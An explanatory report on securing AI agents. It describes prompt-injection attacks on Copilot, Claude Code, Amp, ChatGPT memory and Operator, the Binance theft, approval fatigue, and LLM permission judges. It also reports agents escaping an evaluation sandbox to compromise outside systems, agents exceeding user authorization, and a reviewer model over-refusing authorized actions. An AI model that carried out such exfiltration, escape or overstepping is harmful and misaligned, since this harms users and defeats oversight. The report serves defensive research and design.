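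Anthropic says its defenses within the model couldn't have helped because there was nothing unusual for them to catch, but this is hard to accept in full. The document told the agent to upload the files around it using a key supplied in the same document, which is unusual, and a model better at spotting suspicious instructions might have refused. Even then, the network rule would still have allowed a similar upload if another file had fooled the model.

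Designers can make the same mistake with a list of commands. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for the developer's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran ping, a tool for testing network connections, without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2025 attack in which hidden instructions in a code file led the agent to read secrets, such as API keys, and leak them through the address lookup that ping performs. The rule approved ping by name but didn't limit what the agent could pass to it. The paper recommends narrower permissions, since an agent seldom needs every command with unrestricted arguments.

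A 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email and documents, relied on the user to complete the leak. The attacker sent a message containing a hidden prompt. When the user asked Copilot about the message, such as for a summary, the model searched for private data and put it, in disguised form, into a harmless-looking link in its answer. The data left when the user clicked the link. The software allowed the search because Copilot works with the user's access, and it allowed the link because answers often contain links. The user had no reason to think the link came from anyone but the assistant. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, checking links for hidden data and asking for approval before the agent reads anything sensitive would help, but neither gives a full guarantee, partly because nobody can list every safe web address. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a separate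 Copilot flaw from the following year, could leak data without a click.

A permitted path can also lead to a breach without an outside attacker. In the OpenAI incident mentioned earlier, agents under evaluation reached the internet through a service meant for downloading software packages. The service had far more power than that purpose required, including shared storage that the agents could write to, which let supposedly separate runs communicate. The agents then compromised systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Nobody had to deceive them, so resistance to manipulation would not have been relevant.

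### Requests that carried real authority

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent out a file of cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The attack involved two deceptions, first of the employee and then of the model. The employee received what looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt ready to paste. The model then received that prompt from the employee, whose instructions it is supposed to follow. The employee was authorized to use the agent, and the agent could read the file and reach the outside address. None of these permissions depended on whether the employee had understood the prompt.

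If the employee and the model had each checked the email independently, one might have caught what the other missed. Instead, the employee's mistake removed the model's main reason to treat the email as suspicious. A company that counts its staff and its agent as two independent checks may therefore have less protection than it thinks.

The 24 runs repeated a single prompt, so they measure how reliably the agent obeyed that text, not how often employees fall for such emails or how often differently worded prompts would work. Anthropic's remark that a human contractor would have done the same is plausible but untested. Sending credentials to an unfamiliar address is a strange step in any setup routine, and some contractors would presumably ask about it.

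Calling the supposed colleague might have exposed a false sender, but only if the employee had been suspicious enough to call. The employee also wouldn't have learned from the call what the prompt did. Either the file limits or the network limits that Anthropic recommends would have stopped the attack even if nobody had noticed the deception.

Staff shared the working prompt from the exercise on Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. An agent might follow the prompt rather than read it as evidence, as people in the discussion would. Staff added a distinctive string of text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

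An agent can also act in accounts where the user is logged in. ChatGPT Operator was an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. In a 2025 attack, malicious content in a GitHub issue, a discussion page for a software project, led the agent to a page that the attacker controlled. The agent then went to another website where the user was already logged in, copied the user's personal details and pasted them into the attacker's page. The website's login check worked, since the session belonged to the user, but it could not determine who had asked for the details or where they would be sent.

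*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against asking the user to confirm every page change in such a case, because users may lack the expertise or patience to judge. It favors a sandbox or information-flow control between the two sites, but says that building one for language models remains an open problem.

### A trust question that came too late

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Three of them concerned code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a software project to review a proposed change. The project included a settings file in which the attacker had specified a command for Claude Code to run automatically. When the developer opened the project, Claude Code read the settings and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

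The software treated the attacker's command as part of an ordinary project configuration. The developer reasonably believed that nothing would run before the question appeared, and may have opened the project to find out whether its contents were safe. The model played no part, so training it to resist manipulation could not have helped. A suspicious developer who answered no would not have stopped the attack, because the command had already run by the time the question appeared.

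In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed input from a folder before the user had decided whether to trust it. Anthropic fixed all three by having Claude Code wait to read or run project settings until the user trusts the folder. It advises other designers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration as cautiously as a request from the internet. In these cases, a stranger had written the files, though they seemed trustworthy because they were on the developer's own computer.

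A correct check can fail in a similar way if the thing it checks changes afterward. Cowork's designers had to account for symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. If the software confirms that a link is inside the permitted folder and then follows it, the link can lead to a file outside, so the software has to follow the link first and then check where it leads.

Approving an outside tool has the same weakness over a longer period. A user can inspect a program installed on their own computer and keep it at a fixed version. But a tool that runs on someone else's server can change after the user approves it, so their earlier judgment may no longer apply. Anthropic recommends first testing tools from outside its reviewed directory with fake data. This would expose a tool that is malicious from the start, but it wouldn't protect against an owner who makes the tool malicious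 a month later.

Asking developers at the right point whether they trust a project gives them a chance to reject a malicious one. If they misjudge it and accept, its settings file can still run commands.

### Deception that rewrote the rules

The attack on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, is the clearest case of deception disabling a software defense. Amp had a settings file that listed the commands it could run without asking, and the agent could edit that file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a prompt injection led the agent to add either malicious commands to the list or an attacker-controlled server. Either change let the attacker run code on the developer's machine.

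The harness could then apply its rules perfectly and still carry out the attack, because the attacker had changed the rules. Anderson's 1972 conditions for a reference monitor already ruled out such a design, since they require the monitor to resist tampering. The paper proposes preventing the agent from changing security settings and requiring a person to approve any edit.

In cases like this, multiplying the two defenses' miss rates can understate how many attacks get past both. Suppose 10% of attacks deceive the model, and rules the agent can't change would miss 10% of those, so 1% get past both. If a deceived agent can rewrite the rules, they may miss almost all of the attacks that deceive it, and the share that gets past both rises toward 10%. Testing the rules on their own would not reveal this, because the agent rewrites them only after it has been deceived.

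A related problem affected ChatGPT's memory feature in 2024. The feature stores facts and preferences about the user for later conversations. A malicious document or web page could get ChatGPT's Mac app to store the attacker's instructions as a memory. From then on, the app would send the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained their text.

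Two boundaries failed in this attack. Text from a stranger could enter a store that the system treated as the user's own preferences, and the app could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it. Restricting only which servers the app could contact would stop this leak, but the false memory would still influence later answers. The single deception affected every later conversation, and the user had no obvious reason to become suspicious because those conversations contained nothing from the attacker.

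Memory is now common in agents, and Anthropic expects attackers to exploit it more. An injection can persist in saved instructions, a working folder or the files a scheduled agent keeps between runs, and the agent reloads it each time it starts. Anthropic thinks designers will increasingly need classifiers that inspect this material at the start of a session. An injection can also gain trust when one agent reads untrusted pages and reports to a second, which may trust a report from another agent more than the pages themselves.

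Some products also have a component that can lift the restrictions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and a persuasive injection or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command unsandboxed. Anthropic built the first version of Cowork with the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so no component could grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not report the error to the user. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine, while the code the agent runs stayed inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach.

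### The Binance theft

The largest of these incidents mostly involved deceiving people. On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI has attributed the theft to North Korea, which denies it.

According to Binance's initial report (2026), published five days later, the attack began in June. An engineer who worked on the company's digital wallets searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance's security team noticed something unusual, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. The software defenses had caught the compromise that the engineer missed, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets.

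In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a real recruitment site. The engineer had a live video call with a supposed HR representative, who shared a social media account containing personal photos and videos. He was then interviewed by the supposed chief executive of a fake company. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the interviewers then asked him to download a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 the attackers used the infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs the exchange's transactions.

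The right defense depends on whether the attackers deceived the AI tool or simply used it. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, which could mean either. Constantin writes only that they used the tool along with a compromised computer. Neither description supports calling this step a prompt injection. If the attackers only used an engineer's stolen access, their requests to the tool would have appeared to come from an authorized employee. In that case, making the tool's model more suspicious of outside documents would not have helped, but tighter limits on what the tool could do for that employee might have.

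In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the victim's AI tool. He lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he says. He also calls the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

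The signing service resembles the approved address in the Cowork case. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, the day after the theft, that it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. A private key is the secret number that authorizes payments from a wallet. The attackers didn't need to steal one because they had gained access to a service that could sign transactions for them, so keeping the keys secret was of limited use.

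The theft was also hard to stop because the attackers had used the signing service to give their own program partial control over one of Binance's Ethereum wallets. That permission was recorded on the Ethereum network and worked outside Binance's normal withdrawal system, so suspending withdrawals did not cancel it. The unauthorized transfers ran from 20:05 to 23:56 UTC, and Binance cleared the permission 14 minutes after the last one. Like the false memory in ChatGPT, the permission remained in place after the access used to create it had ended.

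Binance says it has closed the entry points, rebuilt or replaced the affected systems, tightened controls on devices and the wallet service, and expanded its automated detection of unusual behavior. In late November, co-CEO Yi He said the company would limit staff to the information they need for their jobs. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* reports that Binance had loosened some permissions that year as it promoted AI use. This fits Segal's complaint about broad permissions, but it doesn't establish that the loosened permissions contributed to the theft.

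Segal doubts that companies can train employees to recognize a fake interview. Real coding interviews also ask candidates to download and run unfamiliar code, and a fake employer can have a convincing website and staff profiles. His company built a system to detect suspicious activity in video calls, but his main advice is to run the code in a disposable virtual machine. An engineer who did this would have kept the malware off the work computer, even without suspecting anything. He says this "removes the entire attack", which is true of this route if the virtual machine holds nothing valuable and has no access to the company's systems.

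Segal also points out why a deceived engineer might not raise the alarm. Reporting the malware would mean admitting to their employer that they had used a company laptop to look for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but the problem exists at any company. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report such mistakes. Without that promise, a security team may lose the hours or days in which changing credentials would still help.

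### Eleven attacks compared

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* has the broadest comparison of public cases. It examines eleven attacks on commercial agents and AI tools from 2024 and 2025 and assesses each against five long-standing principles of computer security. One is secure information flow, which means that secrets do not reach untrusted places and untrusted material does not gain influence it shouldn't have. Another is tamper resistance, which here means protecting the trusted parts of the system, such as its rules and settings. The fifth, which the paper calls the human weak link, is that designers must allow for people who misunderstand a prompt, set a policy too loosely or write a bug.

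The paper marks information flow for all eleven attacks, so the table gives only the other principles.

| Attack | Boundary that failed | Other principles marked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Between a stranger's message and a search of private data | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | Between the agent's files and the public web | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Between stored secrets and outside servers | Least privilege |
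| Cursor | Between a task ticket and local credentials | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Between secrets and an unrestricted network command | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | Between a web page and the computer's command line | Least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT Operator | Between a logged-in website and an attacker's page | Human weak link |
| ChatGPT memory | Between outside content and stored preferences | Tamper resistance |
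| Amp | Between the agent and its own settings | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Between an uploaded file and code running in the browser | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Between model output and terminal control codes | Complete mediation |

The paper's table marks least privilege six times, complete mediation three times, and tamper resistance and the human weak link twice each. These counts are approximate because the paper's written descriptions sometimes include failures that the table omits. The description of the memory attack also attributes it to a lack of least privilege, and the description of the Cursor attack adds failures of complete mediation and tamper resistance.

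The result for information flow follows partly from the kind of attack the paper collected. In every case, outside text influenced an agent that had access to something valuable, and the paper counts both unwanted influence and leaked data as bad flows. A perfect information-tracking system would presumably have stopped most of these attacks, but existing systems are far from perfect.

Two of the attacks exploited weaknesses that conventional software has had for years. In the DeepSeek case, an uploaded file led the model to produce a script that ran in the user's browser and stole the token that kept the user logged in. In the Terminal DiLLMa case, a command-line program passed the model's output straight to the terminal, which treated some of the characters as commands. Web developers have long known not to run untrusted text as code, but neither program treated the model's output as untrusted.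 For the terminal, the paper suggests filtering dangerous characters out of the model's output, which would work even if the model had been completely deceived.

AI ClickFix is the closest of the eleven to ordinary social engineering. Scammers were already using web pages to trick people into running harmful commands, and the researcher adapted the technique for agents that operate a computer. The agent treated the page's instructions as steps in its task. No software boundary separated the browser from the command line, so the agent could move a command from one to the other. The paper proposes requiring the user's consent before the agent does this, but concedes that this would make the agent less useful and burden the user with security decisions.

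People played a larger part in these failures than the two marks for human weakness may suggest. The Copilot attack needed a user to click a link, and the Cursor attack worked only if a developer had turned off a safeguard. The ClickFix case does have the mark, but the agent was the one deceived. If the principle also covers developers' mistakes, as the paper's definition suggests, it would apply to several more failures, including the decision to let Claude Code run ping without approval.

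The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, and the other comes from the security company Zenity. The paper lists Rehberger's site, Embrace the Red, among its authors' affiliations. Skilled researchers looked for ways to break these products and published what worked. Their findings are good evidence that the boundaries could fail, but the counts do not show which failures criminals exploit most often.

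### Attacks that one defense stopped

Published incidents overrepresent failures because blocked attacks seldom get their own reports. Binance, for example, says its security team detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean operations during 2026, including fake interviews and malware disguised as developer tools. Its report covers these in a short paragraph and is mostly about the attack that succeeded. Binance doesn't say how many of the 57 had already deceived an employee when the team stopped them, so we can't use the number to calculate a success rate for either kind of defense.

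Some of the failures described above also involved a defense that worked or would have worked. In the Cursor attack, a malicious ticket in Jira, a task tracker, led an AI code editor to leak secrets from a developer's computer. The researcher had to change the wording to get past the model's built-in protections. Even then, the attack worked only if the developer had disabled approval for the Jira connection or switched on a mode that runs most actions without asking. With approval on, the developer would have had a chance to stop an action that the model had accepted.

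Software limits can also reduce the damage from a deception they don't prevent. The hidden instructions in the Cowork attack misled the model, but the virtual machine kept the rest of the computer and the stored passwords out of reach, so the attacker could get only what was in the chosen folder. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software across its products, which attackers have been testing for years, has held up. The parts that failed were ones Anthropic had built itself, including the proxy that checked Cowork's destinations.

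Public reports may also miss successful attacks, especially those that use a route the agent is allowed to use. If a malicious document gets an agent to send data out this way, the log contains only a successful, authorized request. Anthropic concludes that a system has to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, because there may be no sign of the attack afterward.

Isolation can make this worse. Companies often run security software that monitors each computer for suspicious activity, but Cowork's customers found that theirs could not detect what happened inside the virtual machine that isolated the agent. This is a failure of non-interference, in which one software defense weakened another. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of the agent's activity afterward, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

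## Does asking a person to approve close the gap?

The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had turned off a setting that makes the agent ask before it acts. Approval requests are the usual way to join the two kinds of defense. The harness holds an action until a person answers, so a deceived model can't skip the question, and the person supplies judgment that a rule can't. If the office assistant tries to pay a supplier's new account, code holds the payment while an employee decides whether to release it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked users to approve actions while the agent was working.

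### Where strict rules need a person

CaMeL and similar systems need approval when untrusted content has to determine a real action, such as paying an emailed bill. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses CaMeL's payment rule, which roughly requires the recipient to come from the user. The rule blocks payment of the emailed bill, so someone has to decide whether to make an exception.

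The same rule can also fail to require approval when it should. Suppose a user tells the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet, and the agent looks up the price online. A malicious page could inflate the price, but the payment would still satisfy the rule because the user named Joe, so nobody would be asked to approve it.

Information-flow control can at least reduce the number of requests, because the harness needs to ask only about actions that break a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals that agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the whole benchmark. Adding labels and policy checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

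Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a whole email as trustworthy. If the email is a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks.

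When a person endorses an email, any instruction hidden in it becomes trusted too, so a single answer matters more. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person will stop every harmful action, so their results measure how often people have to answer but not how well they answer.

### How people answer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

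Experienced users approve everything automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's study, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Experienced users seem to watch the agent's progress instead of checking each step. This can work for code, which a developer can usually restore, but an employee who interrupts the office assistant after it has sent a payment is too late to stop it.

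A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 3% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests, and so would someone who rejected 3% at random. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to plans. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as the choice of method, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

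A better measure is how many harmful requests people catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. People who click quickly also see more requests, which may explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the results to support replacing human approval in its own product. Even so, such a low catch rate is strong evidence that many people approve commands without reading them.

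The decline also fits older research on security warnings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarizes studies in which people paid less attention to warnings as they saw more of them, and often didn't understand permission requests. Habituation is hard to avoid when nearly every request is safe, because approving without reading saves time and almost never causes a visible problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent.

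### What the approver has to know

Even an attentive person can't judge a request they don't understand. Anthropic launched Claude Code with approval requests partly because its typical user is a developer who can read shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Cowork's users do general office work, and Anthropic did not expect them to be able to read these commands, so it relied on a fixed boundary around the agent instead.

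A developer who reads a command before approving it may still not know what it will do. For example, a command that runs a setup script may look routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed all actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on files.

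Approvers, technical or not, may also rely on the agent's own description of an action. If an attacker has deceived the agent, that description can mislead the approver, whose judgment is then no longer an independent check. The approver may also have been deceived already, like the employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise, and would then have no reason to refuse.

An AI office assistant might ask, "Pay $4,800 to Northside Supplies?" An employee who recognizes the supplier and expects an invoice will probably say yes. To judge the request, they would also need to know that the account number is new and came from an email that morning.

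### Replacing the person with a model

Claude Code's auto mode gives most approval decisions to an LLM judge. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no approval. For other actions, the harness sends the judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's own explanations and the tool outputs. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a second pass reasons about the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them. If the judge blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

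Anthropic tested the judge on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had been overeager, meaning it tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The judge missed about 17% of them, though with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. The judge's first pass alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones.

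In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, much more than people did. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

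Wang and colleagues object that guarding one model with another is circular, because an attacker who can deceive the agent may also deceive the model guarding it in the same way. They also argue that none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. This second argument became somewhat weaker in August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans.

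Removing the tools' output partly answers the objection about circularity. Suppose text on a web page leads the agent to try to send a password file to an outside server. The judge receives the request to send passwords and a conversation in which the user never asked for that, but not the page itself. Xiang and colleagues defend this kind of design in general, arguing that some security decisions need a model but that designers should strictly limit what it reads and decides.

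The same restriction sometimes withholds information the judge needs. If an employee tells the office assistant to pay today's invoices, the judge would receive the instruction and a payment to some account, but not the email that supplied the account number. It could not detect that the email looked suspicious or that the number differed from last month's.

Tests against prompt injection suggest that a model reviewer adds protection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the reviewer had little to stop. The effect was clearer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, where Codex's own model reviewer reduced attack success from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapted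 them to the reviewer might succeed more often.

In the tester experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers rejected only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. As a result, 10.4% of the commands got past both, compared with the 9.5% expected if the testers' decisions had been independent of the judge's. A tired or distracted person therefore adds little as a backup to the judge. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to production systems.

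### Risk and ambiguity

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to overwriting the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

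Better models may not solve this problem, because users sometimes don't specify what the agent is allowed to do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the model reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 software operations tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

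The three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope. But 132 of these 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tools' output. The researchers then added one sentence stating the scope to each request, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. The table compares the results with those from a fresh run on the original requests.

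| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | Authorized actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error, but a stronger reviewer did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer for Claude Code, it approved 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions. The number was this low only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and the harness treated each refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, it blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions, compared with 23 for the usual reviewer.

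Xiang and colleagues distinguish ambiguous actions from risky ones, and consider ambiguity the more fundamental reason to involve a person. If an employee tells the office assistant to pay $40,000 to a supplier's usual account, the payment is risky but the request is clear, and a confirmation gives the employee a second chance to notice a mistake. If the employee asks the assistant to reply to all "urgent" emails, each reply may be low-risk, but only the employee knows what counts as urgent, so even a perfect model would have to ask or guess.

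The user is an authority only on what they meant. For example, an employee can say whether "today's invoices" includes one that arrived last night, but someone still needs to call the supplier to verify a new bank account.

### Fewer and better requests

A sandbox can remove many routine approval requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that prompts the user only when the agent tries to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Anthropic reports that this cut permission requests by 84%. If most of the removed requests were harmless, each remaining one is more likely to deserve attention, although people may still approve it out of habit.

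Wang and colleagues suggest asking about ambiguities before the agent starts, when the user is already thinking about the task. The results on scope support this. When Yang and colleagues had the three agents repeat all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. But the researchers wrote the scope statements from the benchmark's answers, so they knew which rule was missing. A real user might not think of that rule, and the agent would then have to notice the ambiguity and ask.

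People may also prefer not to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

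The group with standing rules saw fewer requests than the group that approved each action, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but its rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower. Participants with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under their rules, they had approved 133 themselves. The three designs differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the study why this group approved more, but the results show that reducing the number of requests doesn't necessarily make people better at answering them.

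The content of an approval request therefore also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends telling users whether they can undo an action. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from, using security labels that an attacker can't change. For the Northside Supplies payment, the harness could compare the account number with the one on file and tell the employee that the number is new, that it came from an outside email and that the bank may be unable to reverse the transfer. The harness could write this warning without the model, so deceiving the model would not let an attacker remove it.

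## How can the two be designed to support each other?

In the Northside Supplies case, the harness can warn the employee about the new account number even if an attacker has completely deceived the model, because ordinary code produces the warning. The employee still has to decide what to do. Most proposals for combining the two kinds of defense similarly use code to set limits and a model or a person to judge what the limits can't settle. They differ in how much they leave to the model.

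### Four positions

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* relies on the model the least. It asks designers to assume nothing about how the model behaves, so that the case for the system's security holds with any model. A well-trained model helps because fewer bad requests reach the other defenses, but security must not depend on it alone. The paper also objects to letting a second model authorize actions. People can check a conventional reference monitor against a precise specification, but nobody can specify exactly which actions an LLM judge will allow and when, so nobody can prove that it enforces the policy.

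Xiang and colleagues think that some security decisions need a model. Suppose an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, learns that the address it used has been retired, and proposes a new one. A rule can check that the new address is well formed, but it can't easily determine whether the change makes sense for the task or introduces a risky source of data. Xiang and colleagues would let a model decide, as long as it receives only a structured record of the old plan and the proposed change, and never the web page or email that prompted the change. They accept that this gives no complete guarantee. They aim to make easy attacks fail and successful ones difficult, and they note that human assistants make mistakes too.

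OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie or make threats, so it sets rules for the worker and uses software to cap the refunds each customer can get. OpenAI advises companies to ask what controls a person would need in the agent's job and to build those. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or affordable. None of the current models in SEA resisted every scam.

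The comparison with a worker has a weakness, because an agent may not recognize when to stop and ask. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the processing can continue. The rules may permit both the vendor and the amount, but a renewal is a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to sign. An employee would recognize the new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because no rule covers the case. Companies can give employees fairly loose limits partly because employees know when to stop, so an agent may need tighter limits than a person in the same job.

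Anthropic advises designers to build the boundary around the agent first and shape the model's behavior second, because the environment limits what the agent can do, whatever its training inclines it to do. An agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox, whether the threat is an attacker, a careless user or the model's own ingenuity. A tight boundary also lets people supervise less. Where one isn't available, Anthropic expects security to depend more on the model's defenses.

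All four positions include some limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. They differ mainly over who may change those limits while the agent is working.

### Limits that leave room for judgment

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, describe a policy engine that intercepts every action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In their example, it blocks any purchase over $500 and asks about purchases between $100 and $500. Its rules can also depend on what the agent has just read. For instance, if the agent has processed data from a suspicious source, the engine might stop it from emailing anyone outside the company unless the user approves.

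Fixed rules like these often lack context. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be delivering a summary or leaking a secret, and a simple rule treats both the same way. Google therefore adds defenses based on models, which can use context, although a new attack may fool them. It trains the main model on examples of attacks and uses smaller models to check what the agent reads and writes for signs of an attack. A model can also estimate how likely a plan is to cause harm, and a high estimate can send the plan to a reviewer or trigger stricter rules.

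In this last arrangement, the model's judgment can only make the rules stricter. An attacker who fools the model avoids the extra scrutiny but still faces the ordinary limits. If the model could also relax the rules, an attacker could fool it into lifting those limits. The model will raise some false alarms, and an attacker could deliberately trigger more to delay legitimate payments, though a delay usually costs a company less than a theft.

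Google has also published a working example, a customer-support agent that handles returns. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a test in which a customer with a $149 order demands a $10,000 refund and tells the agent to run code that would expose secrets. A gateway outside the model enforces a transaction limit and blocks the refund. Any code the agent writes runs in a sandbox with no network access. Instructing the model never to refund more than the value of the order would be less reliable, because a prompt injection can override the instruction and a routine model update can change how the model responds to it.

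No honest refund would match the demand used in the test, but a customer who falsely claims that the $149 order never arrived is asking for a refund the limit allows, so the agent or a person has to judge the claim. The limit caps the loss from one successful lie, and skepticism reduces how often lies succeed. The limit also has to apply to the total, as in OpenAI's example of a limit per customer, or a scammer could keep coming back for small sums, as SEA's scammer did.

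### Keeping outside text away from powerful tools

A company can also choose which abilities to combine in one agent. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes input from sources the company doesn't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

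An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its owner with a spam message. The developer could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no real data. The assistant could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

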